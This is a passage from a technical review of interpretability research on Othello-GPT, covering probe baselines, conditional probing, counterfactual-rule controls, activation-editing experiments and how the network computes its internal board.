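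*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) includes a control task that fits Othello more closely. It takes states from different points in a chain of reasoning and shuffles the real labels among states at the same point. The Othello equivalent would pair each set of activations with the board from another game at the same move number. A probe fitted to these pairs could learn only which contents are common on each square at each move, and guessing from that is right about 62% of the time. A probe at 98.6% would therefore have a selectivity of at least 36 points, but we would learn no more from this than from comparing the probe with a lookup of common contents.

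For Othello, high selectivity is not enough to show that a representation genuinely encodes a property, though the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes it to indicate this. A linear probe has little capacity to memorise, but it can still add up facts about who played where, and a control task doesn't measure how accurate the probe would be using those facts alone.

### A floor computed from the moves

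Garg measures exactly that. The floor is the accuracy a decoder can reach from a stated summary of the input, without any access to the network. The ceiling is the accuracy that the full input permits, and the gap between them is the headroom. A probe's normalised score is its share of the headroom:

U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

A score of 0 means the probe does only as well as the summary, 1 means it recovers everything the summary misses, and a negative score means it does worse. For Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1 because the move list determines the board.

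Garg computed floors from the three summaries introduced earlier, which leave out captures. Each summary describes the square whose contents the decoder has to predict, and each includes everything in the previous one. The most detailed summary gives the board as it would be if no disc ever flipped, along with the age of each disc.

The test used the 1,000 random games on which Garg had checked the network's moves. It took eight positions from each game and all 64 squares of each position, giving 512,000 examples. Garg divided these into sets for fitting, selection and testing, keeping all examples from a game in the same set. For each summary, Garg tried linear decoders, small neural networks and gradient-boosted decision trees, and kept the one that did best on the selection games. In the table, accuracy is 89% for the nonlinear probe on black/white/empty and 99% for the linear probe on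 mine/theirs/empty.

| Summary | Floor, black/white/empty | Floor, mine/theirs/empty | Headroom recovered by nonlinear black/white/empty probe | Headroom recovered by linear mine/theirs/empty probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move number and square | 0.62 | 0.62 | 72% | 96% |
| With the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.66 | 68% | 96% |
| With who played the square and when | 0.80 | 0.81 | 45% | 92% |

The simplest summary scores almost the same as the lookup of common contents, about 62%, because both use the same information. The richest summary reaches about 80% without calculating any captures, but most of that accuracy comes from empty squares. On occupied squares alone, the best decoder was right 64–65% of the time, so it got the colour of about a third of the discs wrong using only who placed them and when.

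These floors come from the strongest decoder for each summary, which makes them demanding for a linear probe. Garg also ran the comparison with linear decoders throughout, using the richest summary:

| | Black/white/empty | Mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Floor | 0.762 | 0.803 |
| Ceiling | 1 | 1 |
| Headroom | 0.238 | 0.197 |
| Linear probe | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Normalised score | −0.07 | 0.93 |

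For mine/theirs/empty, the result is (0.986 − 0.803) / (1 − 0.803) = 0.183 / 0.197 = 0.93. For black/white/empty, it is (0.745 − 0.762) / (1 − 0.762) = −0.017 / 0.238 = −0.07. On the same network, then, the linear probe recovers nearly everything that captures add to the board when the labels are mine/theirs/empty, but does slightly worse than a list of who played where when they are black/white/empty.

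The linear floor is lower for black and white than for mine and theirs, probably because the summary records who played each square relative to the player to move. A linear decoder can predict mine and theirs directly from that, but getting a colour requires multiplying it by the turn, which a linear decoder can't do. The stronger decoders can, and their two floors are nearly equal.

Garg fitted the probes on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than earlier studies used, and treats their scores as lower bounds. The smaller sample matters most for black/white/empty. Li and colleagues' linear probe reached 79.6%, which would be a little above the linear floor (a normalised score of 0.14) and just below the floor from the stronger decoders. Their two-layer probe reached 98.3%, which would recover about 91% of the headroom instead of 45%. These calculations are rough because they mix results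 from different games and splits, but they suggest that the 45% reflects the amount of fitting data more than the network. For mine/theirs/empty, the earlier accuracy of 99.6% would raise the score only from 0.93 to 0.98.

Comparing a probe with a floor can overturn a published claim, so beating the floor is some evidence for the claim. Garg applied the same method to probes that predicted a user's age, gender, education and economic status from a chatbot's activations with 94–98% accuracy. A classifier given only the wording of the conversations reached 92–98%, which left the probes almost no room to do better. The conversations were role-played to reveal these attributes, so the probes' high accuracy could not establish that the chatbot had a model of its user.

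A floor also applies only to the data it was computed on. Early in a game, few discs have flipped, so a record of who played where nearly matches the board and a probe can add little to it. Human games need a separate floor, which Garg does not compute. The network trained on championship games reached a best accuracy of 90.6%, which would be less impressive if repeated openings made boards from human games easier to guess than boards from random games.

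### What the activations add to the summary

Comparing two separate scores has a weakness. Imagine a network that stored only which discs had flipped and discarded who played them. A probe on its activations might score below the floor, even though the network had done precisely the work that the summary leaves out. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, raised this problem for language models and suggested fitting one probe to the baseline information B alone and another to B together with the activations H. The measure is the difference:

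gain = accuracy(B and H) − accuracy(B).

The score then measures only what the activations add to B, and doesn't fall when they omit information that B already supplies. When Hewitt and colleagues applied this method to the language model RoBERTa, they found that part-of-speech information lasts much longer through the layers than it had seemed to, and that only the part predictable from the word itself fades.

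Garg also ran this test on Othello-GPT, using the richest summary as B and linear probes throughout. Adding the activations to B changed accuracy from 0.768 to 0.767 for black/white/empty and raised it from 0.808 to 0.989 for mine/theirs/empty. So despite the negative score for black/white/empty, the activations held no extra information about those labels that a linear probe could have combined with the summary.

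Conditional probing also answers the general objection that activations are computed from the moves, so they cannot contain more information about the board than the move list does, and in that sense the network adds nothing. Hewitt and colleagues reply that an encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the plain text, but the plain text is more useful because somebody has already decrypted it. A probe can measure how accessible information is to a limited class of decoders, such as weighted sums. On this view, Othello-GPT's contribution is to turn a list of moves, from which a weighted sum cannot recover the captures, into activations from which it can.

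### How much of the frequent-pattern reading survives

The results on unseen openings had already ruled out stored games, but the floors help test whether the network holds only local move statistics. If its activations held only the last few moves, the length of the game and the layout of the board, a probe would have roughly the information in the second summary, which predicts 66% of squares. A linear probe could not reach 99% with that information. The network might still choose its moves from local statistics even though its activations contain the board, because the floor measures what the activations hold, not how later layers use it.

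The strongest version, a record of the whole game without flips, predicts a linear probe score of about 80%. The actual probe gets fewer than 3% of discs wrong, even if all its errors fall on occupied squares, whereas the decoder given the record gets about 35% wrong. This version is therefore wrong as a full account of what Othello-GPT holds, at least for the network trained on synthetic games.

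Cao and colleagues warn that near-perfect decoding can coexist with memorised sequence statistics. A sceptic who accepts Garg's result has to identify those statistics, which must include some proxy for captures. Garg acknowledges that a floor that approximated flips by rules of thumb would be higher, and the normalised score lower. The richest summary describes one square at a time and omits who played the squares around it. A decoder with that information could guess, for instance, that a black disc between two more recent white ones has probably changed colour.

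Nobody seems to have published such a floor. With the probe at 0.986, a floor of 0.90 would give a normalised score of 0.86, and a floor of 0.95 would give 0.72. The score would fall to one half only if the floor reached 0.972, which would require the sceptic's predictor to get about 95% of the discs right. A predictor that accurate would itself be following the position closely, and the disagreement would be about whether a collection of approximate rules counts as tracking the board.

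There is also no obvious point at which to stop adding information to the summary. If the decoder were told at once who played on each of the 64 squares and when, it would have the complete order of play, and a powerful enough decoder could work out every capture. The floor would then equal the ceiling. Each floor therefore tests only one specific alternative explanation.

### Asking for the board under different rules

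A different control doesn't require naming the alternative. It comes from *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023). Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on 500,000 short random programs. Each program moves a robot around an 8×8 grid with five instructions: move, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up. In the training text, each program comes after five pairs of grids that show the state before and after it runs, but not the states in between. Jin and Rinard then trained probes to predict parts of those intermediate states from the network's activations as it wrote a program. These parts were the robot's direction, its position relative to the start and whether it faced an obstacle.

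As with Othello, the activations might contain only a record of the starting grids and the instructions so far, and the probe might have learned to carry out the instructions itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed the meanings of the instructions but kept the network and its activations the same. They ran the same programs under the new meanings and trained new probes to predict the resulting steps from the original activations. If the activations are only a record, these probes should do as well as the original ones, but if the network has computed the original steps, the new steps should be harder to predict.

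They tried two sets of false rules. One swapped left and right turns. The other changed the meaning of all five instructions, so that "turn right", for example, moved the robot forward. The scores below are the geometric mean of the probes' accuracy on the three features, in percent.

| Probe | Real rules | Left and right swapped | All instructions reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
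| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe scored worse under the false rules. When left and right were swapped, scores fell less for the more powerful probes, which can do more of the conversion themselves. When all instructions were reassigned, the score fell most for the probe with one hidden layer (12.4 points) and least for the probe with two (6.2). Early in training, when the network kept writing the same few programs, swapping left and right made no difference, as one would expect if the probe was working out the answers itself at that stage.

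The larger gap in the last column is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the reassigned rules may make the robot's direction harder to work out from any source. Four of the five instructions turn the robot under those rules, compared with two under the real rules, so its direction changes more often. Swapping left and right keeps the difficulty nearly constant, and the gap then ranges from 5.9 points for the linear probe to 1.7 for the largest one. Jin and Rinard find these gaps statistically significant, but the gaps are modest.

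Jin and Rinard point out that random labels could not have replaced this control. Giving each state a random label destroys the connection between the instructions and the result, so a probe would fail even if it could carry out a program perfectly. The false rules therefore have to be learnable from the record by the same kind of procedure as the real ones.

For Othello, the control would keep the trained network, the games and the saved activations, but replay every game under a different capture rule. That rule has to be about as hard to apply as the real one and produce a board that is not a simple relabelling of the real one. Swapping the two colours or reflecting the board would not work, because a probe could convert the real board to the new one just by relabelling its outputs. Removing flips would make the rule too easy, because the board would then only record who played where.

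*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) describes a variant, NoMidFlip, that comes close. It has the same starting position and test for legal moves as Othello, but a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. If White traps three black discs in a row, all three turn white in the standard game, but in NoMidFlip the middle one stays black.

1. Replay each standard game with NoMidFlip's captures, leaving the moves and the player of each move unchanged. Where a move traps nothing on the altered board, the disc is placed and nothing flips.
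2. Fit one probe to the real boards and another of the same design to the altered boards, using the same activations.
3. Compare their accuracy on the squares where the two boards differ. The boards agree on every empty square and on many discs, and those would hide most of the gap.
4. Repeat the comparison on an untrained network, to see how much of the gap arises because one rule is harder than the other.

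If Othello-GPT held only a record of moves, the two probes should do about equally well on the disputed squares, apart from any difference in difficulty. If it tracks the real board, the probe for the altered board should do clearly worse. This comparison would also test the rules of thumb that Garg's floor leaves out. General clues about which discs tend to flip should help both probes, whereas the results of the real captures should help only the probe for the real board. The control would be most useful for two-layer probes, which might be able to compute some captures themselves.

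No one seems to have published this control for Othello-GPT. Chawla and colleagues compare probes for standard Othello with probes for NoMidFlip, but in networks trained on both games, where representing both boards is useful. They also trained a network on standard games alone, and fitting a probe for NoMidFlip boards to that network would provide the control.

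## Changing the internal board and watching the moves

Garg's floors show that a linear probe reads the board from Othello-GPT far more accurately than a record of who played where would allow. But the probe could do this even if the network didn't use the board to choose moves. To test whether the network does, researchers change the activations so that the probe reads a different board, let the network finish its computation, and check whether the predicted moves are legal on the new board or the old one.

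In the first of the two five-move games compared earlier (f5, f6, e6, f4, e3), the disc on f5 is white and White has six legal moves. If f5 were black, only d2, d6 and f2 would remain legal, because the other three moves (c5, d3 and d7) each trap black discs against the white disc on f5. Suppose a researcher edits the activations so that the probe reads f5 as black and every other square as before. If the network uses its internal board to predict moves, as the world-model view holds, the probabilities of c5, d3 and d7 should drop from about one sixth to almost zero, and the other three should rise to about one third. If the network instead predicts from the move list without using its internal board, all six probabilities should stay the same, since the list has not changed. An edit that only disrupted the network would also change the predictions, but there would be no reason to expect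 it to remove exactly those three moves.

### The gradient edit

Li and colleagues made the first edits of this kind, using their two-layer probe for black, white and empty. A two-layer probe has no single direction for "black", so they used its gradient to determine which way to move the activations.

1. Run the network on a partial game up to a chosen layer, and take the vector x at the last move position.
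2. Compute the probe's loss L(p(x), B′), where B′ is the desired board. The loss is large as long as the probe still reads the old colour.
3. Replace x with x − α ∂L/∂x, where α is a small step size, and repeat. The weights of the network and the probe stay fixed, and only x changes.
4. Let the next layer compute its output from the edited vector, then edit that output in the same way. Continue to the last layer, and read off the predicted moves.

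The edit has to be repeated at later layers because each layer's attention brings in information from earlier move positions, which still reflect the old board. In one example from Li and colleagues, the first edit changed the colour of the disc on C4, but the next layer restored the old colour. The new colour held after further edits at later layers.

One vector represents all 64 squares, so editing it to change one square could also change others. Li and colleagues tried adding the loss on the unchanged squares, with weights from 0.1 to 0.9, and found no clear benefit.

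They tested the edit on 1,000 boards that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. Each edited board differed from the real one in a single square. If N moves were legal on the edited board, they took the network's N highest-ranked squares and counted the illegal squares among them plus the legal squares missing from them. Without the edit, the average was 2.68 errors on reachable boards and 2.59 on unreachable ones. With the edit, it fell to 0.12 and 0.06. Each illegal square included means a legal one is missing, so any case with a mistake has at least two errors, and at most 6% of the reachable cases and 3% of the unreachable ones contained a mistake.

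These results come from the best starting layer, with edits after layers 4 to 8. Starting earlier disturbs layers that don't yet represent the board reliably. Starting only at the deepest layers changes the probe's output but leaves the network too little computation to update its moves.

### Adding a direction

The discovery of the mine/theirs/empty coding made a simpler edit possible. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg used

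x′ = x + αv,

where v is the linear probe's direction for the desired label on the chosen square and α sets the strength. In the example above, White is to move, so the white disc on f5 counts as "mine". To make it black, the researcher adds the "theirs" direction for f5. A single addition at each layer replaces the repeated gradient steps. The same method can erase a disc by adding the "empty" direction.

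| Edit | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Flip a disc, after move 30 | 1.99 | 0.11 |
| Subtract the "flipped" direction | 1.69 | 0.49 |

Vector addition therefore works about as well as the gradient edit, which scored 0.12 for flipping and 0.11 for erasing on the same measure. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) also rebuilt the linear probes and reports near-perfect edits using the probes' directions.

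The erasing result may look slightly better than it should, because the probe's "empty" directions overlap with those that raise a move's score. Adding "empty" for f5 could raise the score of f5 directly, without any computation from the board. Flips avoid this problem because the edited square is occupied before and after, and the moves that should appear or disappear are all on other squares, so the network has to compute how f5 affects them.

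The last row of the table covers the separate signal for discs that flipped on the latest move. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg picked one of those discs at random and subtracted its "flipped" direction, and the network's predictions moved most of the way towards those for a board on which the disc had not flipped. The network evidently uses this signal as well, although this edit shifts the predictions less fully than changing the disc's label directly.

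### Why unreachable boards matter

The training data contain no continuations from boards that no game can produce, so a network that predicted moves by recalling sequences would have nothing to recall for them. The low error on these boards is therefore evidence that the network computes its moves from the contents of the squares. It is also evidence against the network relying mainly on local move statistics, because an edit doesn't change the recent moves.

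A later experiment confirms that edits work about equally well whether or not a legal game can reach the edited board. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) trained their own network on standard Othello, flipped one disc in each of 1,000 positions, and searched exhaustively for a legal game that ended on the edited board. They found such a game for 441 of the boards, ruled it out for 555, and could not settle the other four.

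Li and colleagues call the unreachable boards a stringent test because they are far from anything in the training data. This is true of the whole board but less true of its parts. An edited board differs from a real one in a single disc, and almost any arrangement of three or four neighbouring squares on it also occurs in ordinary games. Nanda's neuron that detects a capture from C0 would switch off after an edit to D1, whether or not the resulting board is reachable. A network made of many such heuristics would pass the test as well as one that applied the general rule. The edits therefore show that the network uses its internal board, but not whether it does so through the general rule or many heuristics.

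Li and colleagues found that whatever part of the network uses the internal board follows the rule's logic closely. They chose a predicted move, edited each square in turn, and recorded how far the move's probability fell. In the network trained on synthetic games, the squares with a large effect were almost exactly those that made the move legal. When a move trapped several discs in one line, only the one next to the move had an effect. This is correct, because changing the colour of any other trapped disc still leaves at least one disc trapped. When a move made captures along two lines, breaking one line did not cancel the move, which is also correct. In the network trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if that network predicts good moves as well as legal ones.

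### Where edits fail although the probe succeeds

Zhang and colleagues edited the network's activations one layer at a time. They took a position with two possible next moves, A and B, gave the network B, and changed the activations at one layer to match the board after A. They then compared the network's scores for all following moves with those it produces when given A, averaging over 50 games. The edit worked mostly in the middle layers and early in the game. It had no effect in the last two layers, although linear probes read the board there with 99.5% accuracy.

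The network may still use the board to find the legal moves, but do so before the last layers, so that changing the board there comes too late. Brodjian and colleagues found evidence for this by restricting attention in a network they had trained. When they stopped the last two layers from reading earlier move positions, the average loss rose by only 0.013. It rose by 0.076 when they restricted the last three layers, and by more than 0.258 when they restricted four or more. The network has therefore collected most of what it needs from the move list by about the fifth layer, and the remaining layers work mainly on the vector at the current position.

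Zhang and colleagues also trained smaller networks. A network with one layer and one attention head predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. A linear probe could read much of the board from it, but editing that board did not change its predictions as expected. A network with four layers and one head behaved much like the full-sized one. The researchers conclude that shallow networks represent the board but do not use it to predict moves.

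The result for one-layer networks is weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests. The probe reads the vector after the only layer, and the network then computes its move scores with little more than a weighted sum, which cannot compute whether a move is legal. An edit at that point would fail even if the layer had used some version of the board internally. The experiment does show that a board can be decoded from a point in the network where later computation cannot use it.

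Edits are also less reliable in chess. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, trained a 12-layer network on the moves of 94 million online games and fitted linear probes for the piece on each square. Their edit adds a probe direction u to the activations x at a strength that depends on the size of x:

x′ = x + η (‖LayerNorm(x)‖ / ‖u‖) u.

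LayerNorm is the standard rescaling that a transformer applies before each computation, so η sets the size of the edit relative to the rescaled vector. The experiment used η = 0.5. Much smaller values had little effect, and values above about 5 made the network output nonsense. Edits succeeded 88% of the time, measured by the probability the network gave to legal moves.

Davis and colleagues compared this with edits based on sparse autoencoders, which re-express each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set (here 12,288 features for vectors of 768 numbers). In theory, these features should separate concepts that the raw activations mix together, and so allow cleaner edits. These edits succeeded only 41% of the time. How a researcher extracts a direction can therefore determine whether an edit works, even with the same network and board. Davis and Sukthankar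 (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, also found that an edit's strength should decrease exponentially with the length of the move list if the outputs are to remain valid.

A failed edit is therefore ambiguous. The network may not use the information, or the edit may have come too late, been too weak, or left a second copy untouched. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that they had to edit enough layers to change the predictions. They suggest that later layers may still draw on information from earlier ones, or may undo the edit.

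### Can a successful edit mislead?

An edit can also succeed through a part of the network that plays no role in ordinary predictions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this happens in activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. Let a and b be the activations for two inputs, and let v be a direction of length 1. Patching along v gives

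b′ = b + (v·a − v·b)v,

so that b′ has the same value along v as a. If the output then changes to what the network would produce for the first input, it is natural to conclude that v carries the relevant information.

Makelov and colleagues show that v can instead be a mixture of two unrelated directions:

v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2.

The disconnected direction differs between the two inputs, but no later part of the network uses it. The dormant direction has the same value for both inputs, but changing that value would affect the output. Suppose the values along these two directions are (2, 0) for a and (−2, 0) for b. The value along v is then √2 for a and −√2 for b, so patching adds 2√2 times v, which is (2, 2), and b′, the patched version of b, is (0, 2). The output depends only on the second number, which is 0 in both ordinary runs and 2 after the patch, so the patch changes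 the output through a pathway that neither ordinary run used.

One real example comes from a language model that had to work out which of two named people receives something. A single direction inside a feed-forward layer seemed to carry the order of the names, even though that layer contributes almost nothing to the task. Something similar can happen when researchers change a fact by editing a model's weights, which may explain why such edits work even on layers where the fact does not seem to be stored.

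In Othello-GPT, the probe's direction for f5 might combine a part that tracks the disc but affects nothing with a part that affects the moves only when an experimenter changes the activations along it. Vector addition may be especially prone to this problem because a large α can push the activations outside their usual range.

Makelov and colleagues themselves argue that edits to the residual stream, where the Othello edits take place, are less prone to the illusion. Their clearest cases are inside feed-forward layers, which expand the vector and then compress it again. The compression discards many directions in the expanded vector, so those directions are disconnected. The residual stream has fewer disconnected directions because every later layer reads from it.

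The Othello directions are also less likely to be illusory because researchers found them by fitting probes to read the board accurately. Makelov and colleagues found their illusory directions by searching for those that change the output most, which favors directions with a dormant component. A dormant direction hardly varies, so including it would not make a probe more accurate. This protection is incomplete because researchers chose the strength and layers of their edits by how well the edits worked.

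A dormant pathway would also have to do more in Othello than in the two-name example, where it only has to switch between two answers. The same f5 direction has to remove the moves c5, d3 and d7 in one position and change other moves in another, depending on the surrounding squares. To do this correctly in a thousand positions, the pathway would have to combine f5 with the rest of the board according to the rule. It is hard to see why training would build such a mechanism and leave it unused.

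### Four sets of rules

All the edits on Othello so far used the standard rules. Brodjian and colleagues asked whether the rules determine if a network's internal board can be edited. They trained one network for each of four games, with the same design (eight layers, width 512), the same training procedure and 18 million random games per network.

| Game | Where a player may place a disc | Flips |
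|---|---|---|
| Standard | Where it traps opposing discs | Yes, 2.2 per move |
| Adjacent-flip | Next to one of the player's own discs, including diagonally | Yes, 0.27 per move |
| Adjacent-noflip | Next to one of the player's own discs, including diagonally | No |
| Standard-noflip | Where it traps opposing discs | No |

In the fourth game, a disc's colour depends only on its square, because every playthrough fills the same checkerboard in a different order. The four starting discs alternate in colour along rows and columns. A new disc has to trap an opposing one, so it lands two squares away from a disc of its own colour and continues the pattern. Discs on the same diagonal all have the same colour, so a move can never trap a disc diagonally.

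Each edit flipped one disc after 20 real moves, and the researchers kept only cases where the flip changed the legal moves. They compared three methods, writing z for the vector at the last move position and s* for the desired board.

Pseudoinverse injection uses the linear probe, which reads the board as Wz + b:

z* = z + αW⁺(s* − Wz − b).

The term in brackets is the difference between the desired board and the probe's current output. W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, converts this difference into the smallest change in z that would remove it when α = 1. The method edits z once, at a single layer.

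Gradient steering closely follows Li and colleagues' method. It takes 100 steps along the gradient of a two-layer probe, at a starting layer and every later layer.

The inverse map is a small network g that learns to predict the activations from the board, the reverse of what a probe does. The edit replaces the whole activation vector at one layer with z* = g(s*). This edit can work even if the probes' directions are useless for editing.

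To score an edit, they looked only at the squares whose legality should change and measured the prediction's distance from two targets, the correct forecast for the original board (d_old) and the correct forecast for the edited one (d_new). The score is

Edit Index = (d_old − d_new) / (d_old + d_new).

The index is −1 if the prediction still matches the original board and +1 if it matches the edited one. In the f5 example, the probabilities of c5, d3 and d7 should each fall from 1/6 to 0. If an edit lowered each to 1/24, d_old would be 3/24, d_new would be 1/24 and the index would be 0.5. A second measure, Edit Fidelity, is the fraction of the error over all squares that the edit removes, so it is lower if the edit makes the rest of the prediction worse. Brodjian and colleagues count an edit as successful if the index is at least 0.4 and the fidelity at least 0.25.

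They also scored how well linear probes read each board, where 0 means no better than always guessing each square's most common contents and 1 is perfect.

| Game | Probe on the move list | Probe on untrained network | Probe on trained network | Index, no edit | Index, pseudoinverse | Index, gradient | Index, inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.98 | −0.93 | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
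| Adjacent-flip | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.95 | −0.96 | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent-noflip | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.99 | −0.96 | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard-noflip | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.98 | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

All three methods succeed on standard Othello. An index of +0.82 means the prediction is about ten times closer to the forecast for the edited board than to the forecast for the original. On standard-noflip, the linear probe recovers the board perfectly, but editing along its directions raises the index only from −0.98 to −0.95. The probe is also perfect on an untrained network and on the bare move list, so its score doesn't show what the trained network learned. The standard-noflip network would look like the best example of a world model among the four if judged by probe accuracy alone.

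Poor prediction does not explain the failures, since every network's loss was within 1% of the best possible, relative to a guess that ignores the game. Chance doesn't explain the main contrast either. Across retraining runs with other random seeds, the successful scores had a standard deviation below 0.04, although the +0.35 for adjacent-flip varied much more.

Unreachable boards are a more serious alternative explanation. Without flips, the number of moves fixes the number of discs of each colour, so no game can reach a board with one disc changed. Brodjian and colleagues therefore flipped two discs of opposite colours in adjacent-noflip, which can produce reachable boards. The inverse map then succeeded (+0.88), but both probe-based methods still failed. The inverse map also succeeded on single flips (+0.86) when they fitted it only to positions after move 20, even though those flips produce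 unreachable boards. That map also worked at nearby even-numbered moves but failed at odd-numbered ones, when the other player is to move. This network therefore uses the colours, but apparently in a form that no single edit can change throughout the game.

### One layer at a time

The inverse map shows where in the network the standard board can be changed. The table gives the map's results after each layer, next to the score of a two-layer probe.

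| After layer | Probe score | Edit Index | Edit Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | −0.20 | −0.99 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.03 | −0.64 |
| 3 | 0.93 | +0.26 | −0.14 |
| 4 | 0.95 | +0.57 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.97 | +0.81 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.97 | +0.39 | −0.21 |
| 7 | 0.98 | +0.22 | −1.03 |
| 8 | 0.98 | +0.16 | −2.08 |

The probe keeps improving through the last layer, but edits succeed only when made just after layers 4 and 5. This matches what Zhang and colleagues found with a different method. Brodjian and colleagues also replaced the activations with g(s) for the real, unedited board. If later layers need only the board, this replacement should change nothing, but it kept the error low only at the same two layers. They describe this as a bottleneck. The network assembles the board in its early layers, relies on it around layers 4 and 5, and then expands it into the details of its prediction.

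This result also weakens the dormant-pathway objection. The inverse map learns the typical activations for each board. A dormant direction has the same value on every board in ordinary play, so the map gives it that value and the edit leaves it unchanged. If the edit changes the moves correctly, the effect must come from directions that normally vary with the board. Averaging the activations from the ten training positions closest to the edited board failed (−0.09), so the map does more than retrieve stored examples.

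### The causal state

Brodjian and colleagues explain the differences between games through an idea from computational mechanics, a theory of how much of the past a predictor has to keep. Two histories x and x′ belong to the same causal state if they lead to the same predictions about everything that follows:

x ~ x′ if and only if P(future | x, u) = P(future | x′, u) for every u.

Here u stands for future external inputs, such as camera movements. Othello has none, so two move lists share a causal state when each possible continuation has the same probability after one list as after the other. The causal state is the smallest summary of the past that allows the best possible prediction. To predict that well, a network has to distinguish histories in different causal states, but distinguishing histories within the same state doesn't improve its predictions.

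In standard Othello, the board and the player to move determine the probabilities of all later moves, so the causal state needs no other information. It must include most of the disc colours. The two five-move games whose boards differ only on f5 fill the same squares but allow different next moves, so they belong to different causal states. In standard-noflip, the filled squares and the player to move always determine the board, so the network never has to represent colour separately. A probe can still recover the colours from which squares are filled, but an edit that changes a white disc to black relies on a distinction the network had no reason to learn.

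The explanation is less complete for adjacent-noflip. Players must place each disc next to one of their own, so colours affect the legal moves and the causal state should be nearly as detailed as the board. The definition alone would therefore not predict that probe-based edits fail. Brodjian and colleagues suggest that simpler rules leave more alternatives to the board that predict equally well. For instance, a disc that never flips keeps the colour of the player who placed it, so the network could look up the colour in the earlier moves when needed, without assembling a complete board at the current position. In one experiment consistent with this idea, writing the edit at both the current position and the position where the disc was placed raised the inverse map's index from −0.03 to +0.40, though the probe-based methods still failed.

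A more direct test of the theory used Rayworld, an artificial world in which two discs move at constant speed. The network receives each moment as a row of brightness values and predicts the next row. Probes could read the discs' positions from the activations, but editing the activations along the probes' directions failed. The theory implies that a network must keep a fuller state when it has to prepare for more possible futures. In a new version, the network therefore had to commit to a state before it received the viewpoint for its next prediction. With rows of eight values, pseudoinverse injection improved from +0.21 to +0.55 and gradient steering from −0.07 to +0.42. When the network could access the whole history after receiving the viewpoint, the gain disappeared, as the theory predicts. The improvement was smaller with rows of 128 values.

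All these scores are for a single prediction. At the next step, a transformer rereads the original history, which contradicts the edit. In Rayworld, one edit's score fell from +0.61 to −0.63 after one step. To make the edit last, Brodjian and colleagues had to rewrite the earlier frames to match it.

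## How the network works out the board

The edits show that Othello-GPT uses an internal board to choose its moves, but they don't show how it works out that board from a list of moves. It could apply a general capture rule, or it could add up many heuristics, each right in many positions, so that the total is usually correct. A general rule should work the same way all over the board, whereas heuristics should show up as separate neurons for separate squares, and some of them should push a square towards the wrong label until others outweigh them.

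### Why the network cannot replay the game

The network has eight layers, so it can make at most eight board updates in a row, far fewer than the 60 or so needed to replay a whole game. This is because each layer, when processing a move, can use the previous layer's output for earlier moves but not its own output for them. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* points out that this makes it surprising that the network marks the discs that have just flipped, since a move-by-move update would use those marks.

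*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun, Karvonen and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known account of what the network does instead. A reader's comment on the post points out that if the board is complete after the sixth layer, later positions can't read it until the seventh, when their own boards should already be finished. The network therefore has to build each board from earlier boards that were still incomplete. The commenter suggests that an "incomplete" board here is one that is probably right, which heuristics can produce. Any method that works in eight layers has to handle many moves at once, so even a network that tracks the game would be expected to use local rules in parallel.

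### Finding the occupied squares

The network works out almost immediately which squares are occupied. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg's probe told empty squares from occupied ones with 76.8% accuracy before the first layer, when each vector reflects only the latest move and its place in the list. After the attention part of the first layer, the accuracy was 98.9%.

*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a note published with Lin and colleagues' post, traces how the network identifies empty squares. In the first layer, each of the 60 playable squares seems to have one neuron that fires only when a player has just moved there. One attention head brings in the previous move, another brings in the move before that, and three others attend to all earlier moves by one player or the other. The note examines only the first two heads in detail and conjectures that the rest work in the same way.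 Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg identified the same five heads, and their analysis of the weights supports the conjecture. The heads' output for a played square points almost directly away from the probe's "empty" direction, with an average cosine similarity of −0.86 (−1 would be exactly opposite).

### Following a disc through the network

The network takes longer to work out colours because it has to combine a disc's earlier colour with the effect of the latest move. Maar (2025) proposes in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* that attention supplies the earlier colour. Most heads attend mainly either to positions an even number of moves back or to positions an odd number back. This suits the mine/theirs coding, in which a disc that nobody flips changes its label on every move. A head that reads even distances can therefore copy the labels unchanged, while a head that reads odd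 distances has to swap them.

The heads' attention hardly varies between games and mostly favours recent moves. For a disc on square s, their combined output is roughly a weighted vote,

score(s) ≈ Σₖ aₖ cₖ(s),

where cₖ(s) is +1 if the disc's label k moves ago implies "mine" now and −1 if it implies "theirs". The weight aₖ tends to shrink with distance and is larger if the disc flipped on that move, so the vote tends to return the colour the disc took when it last flipped.

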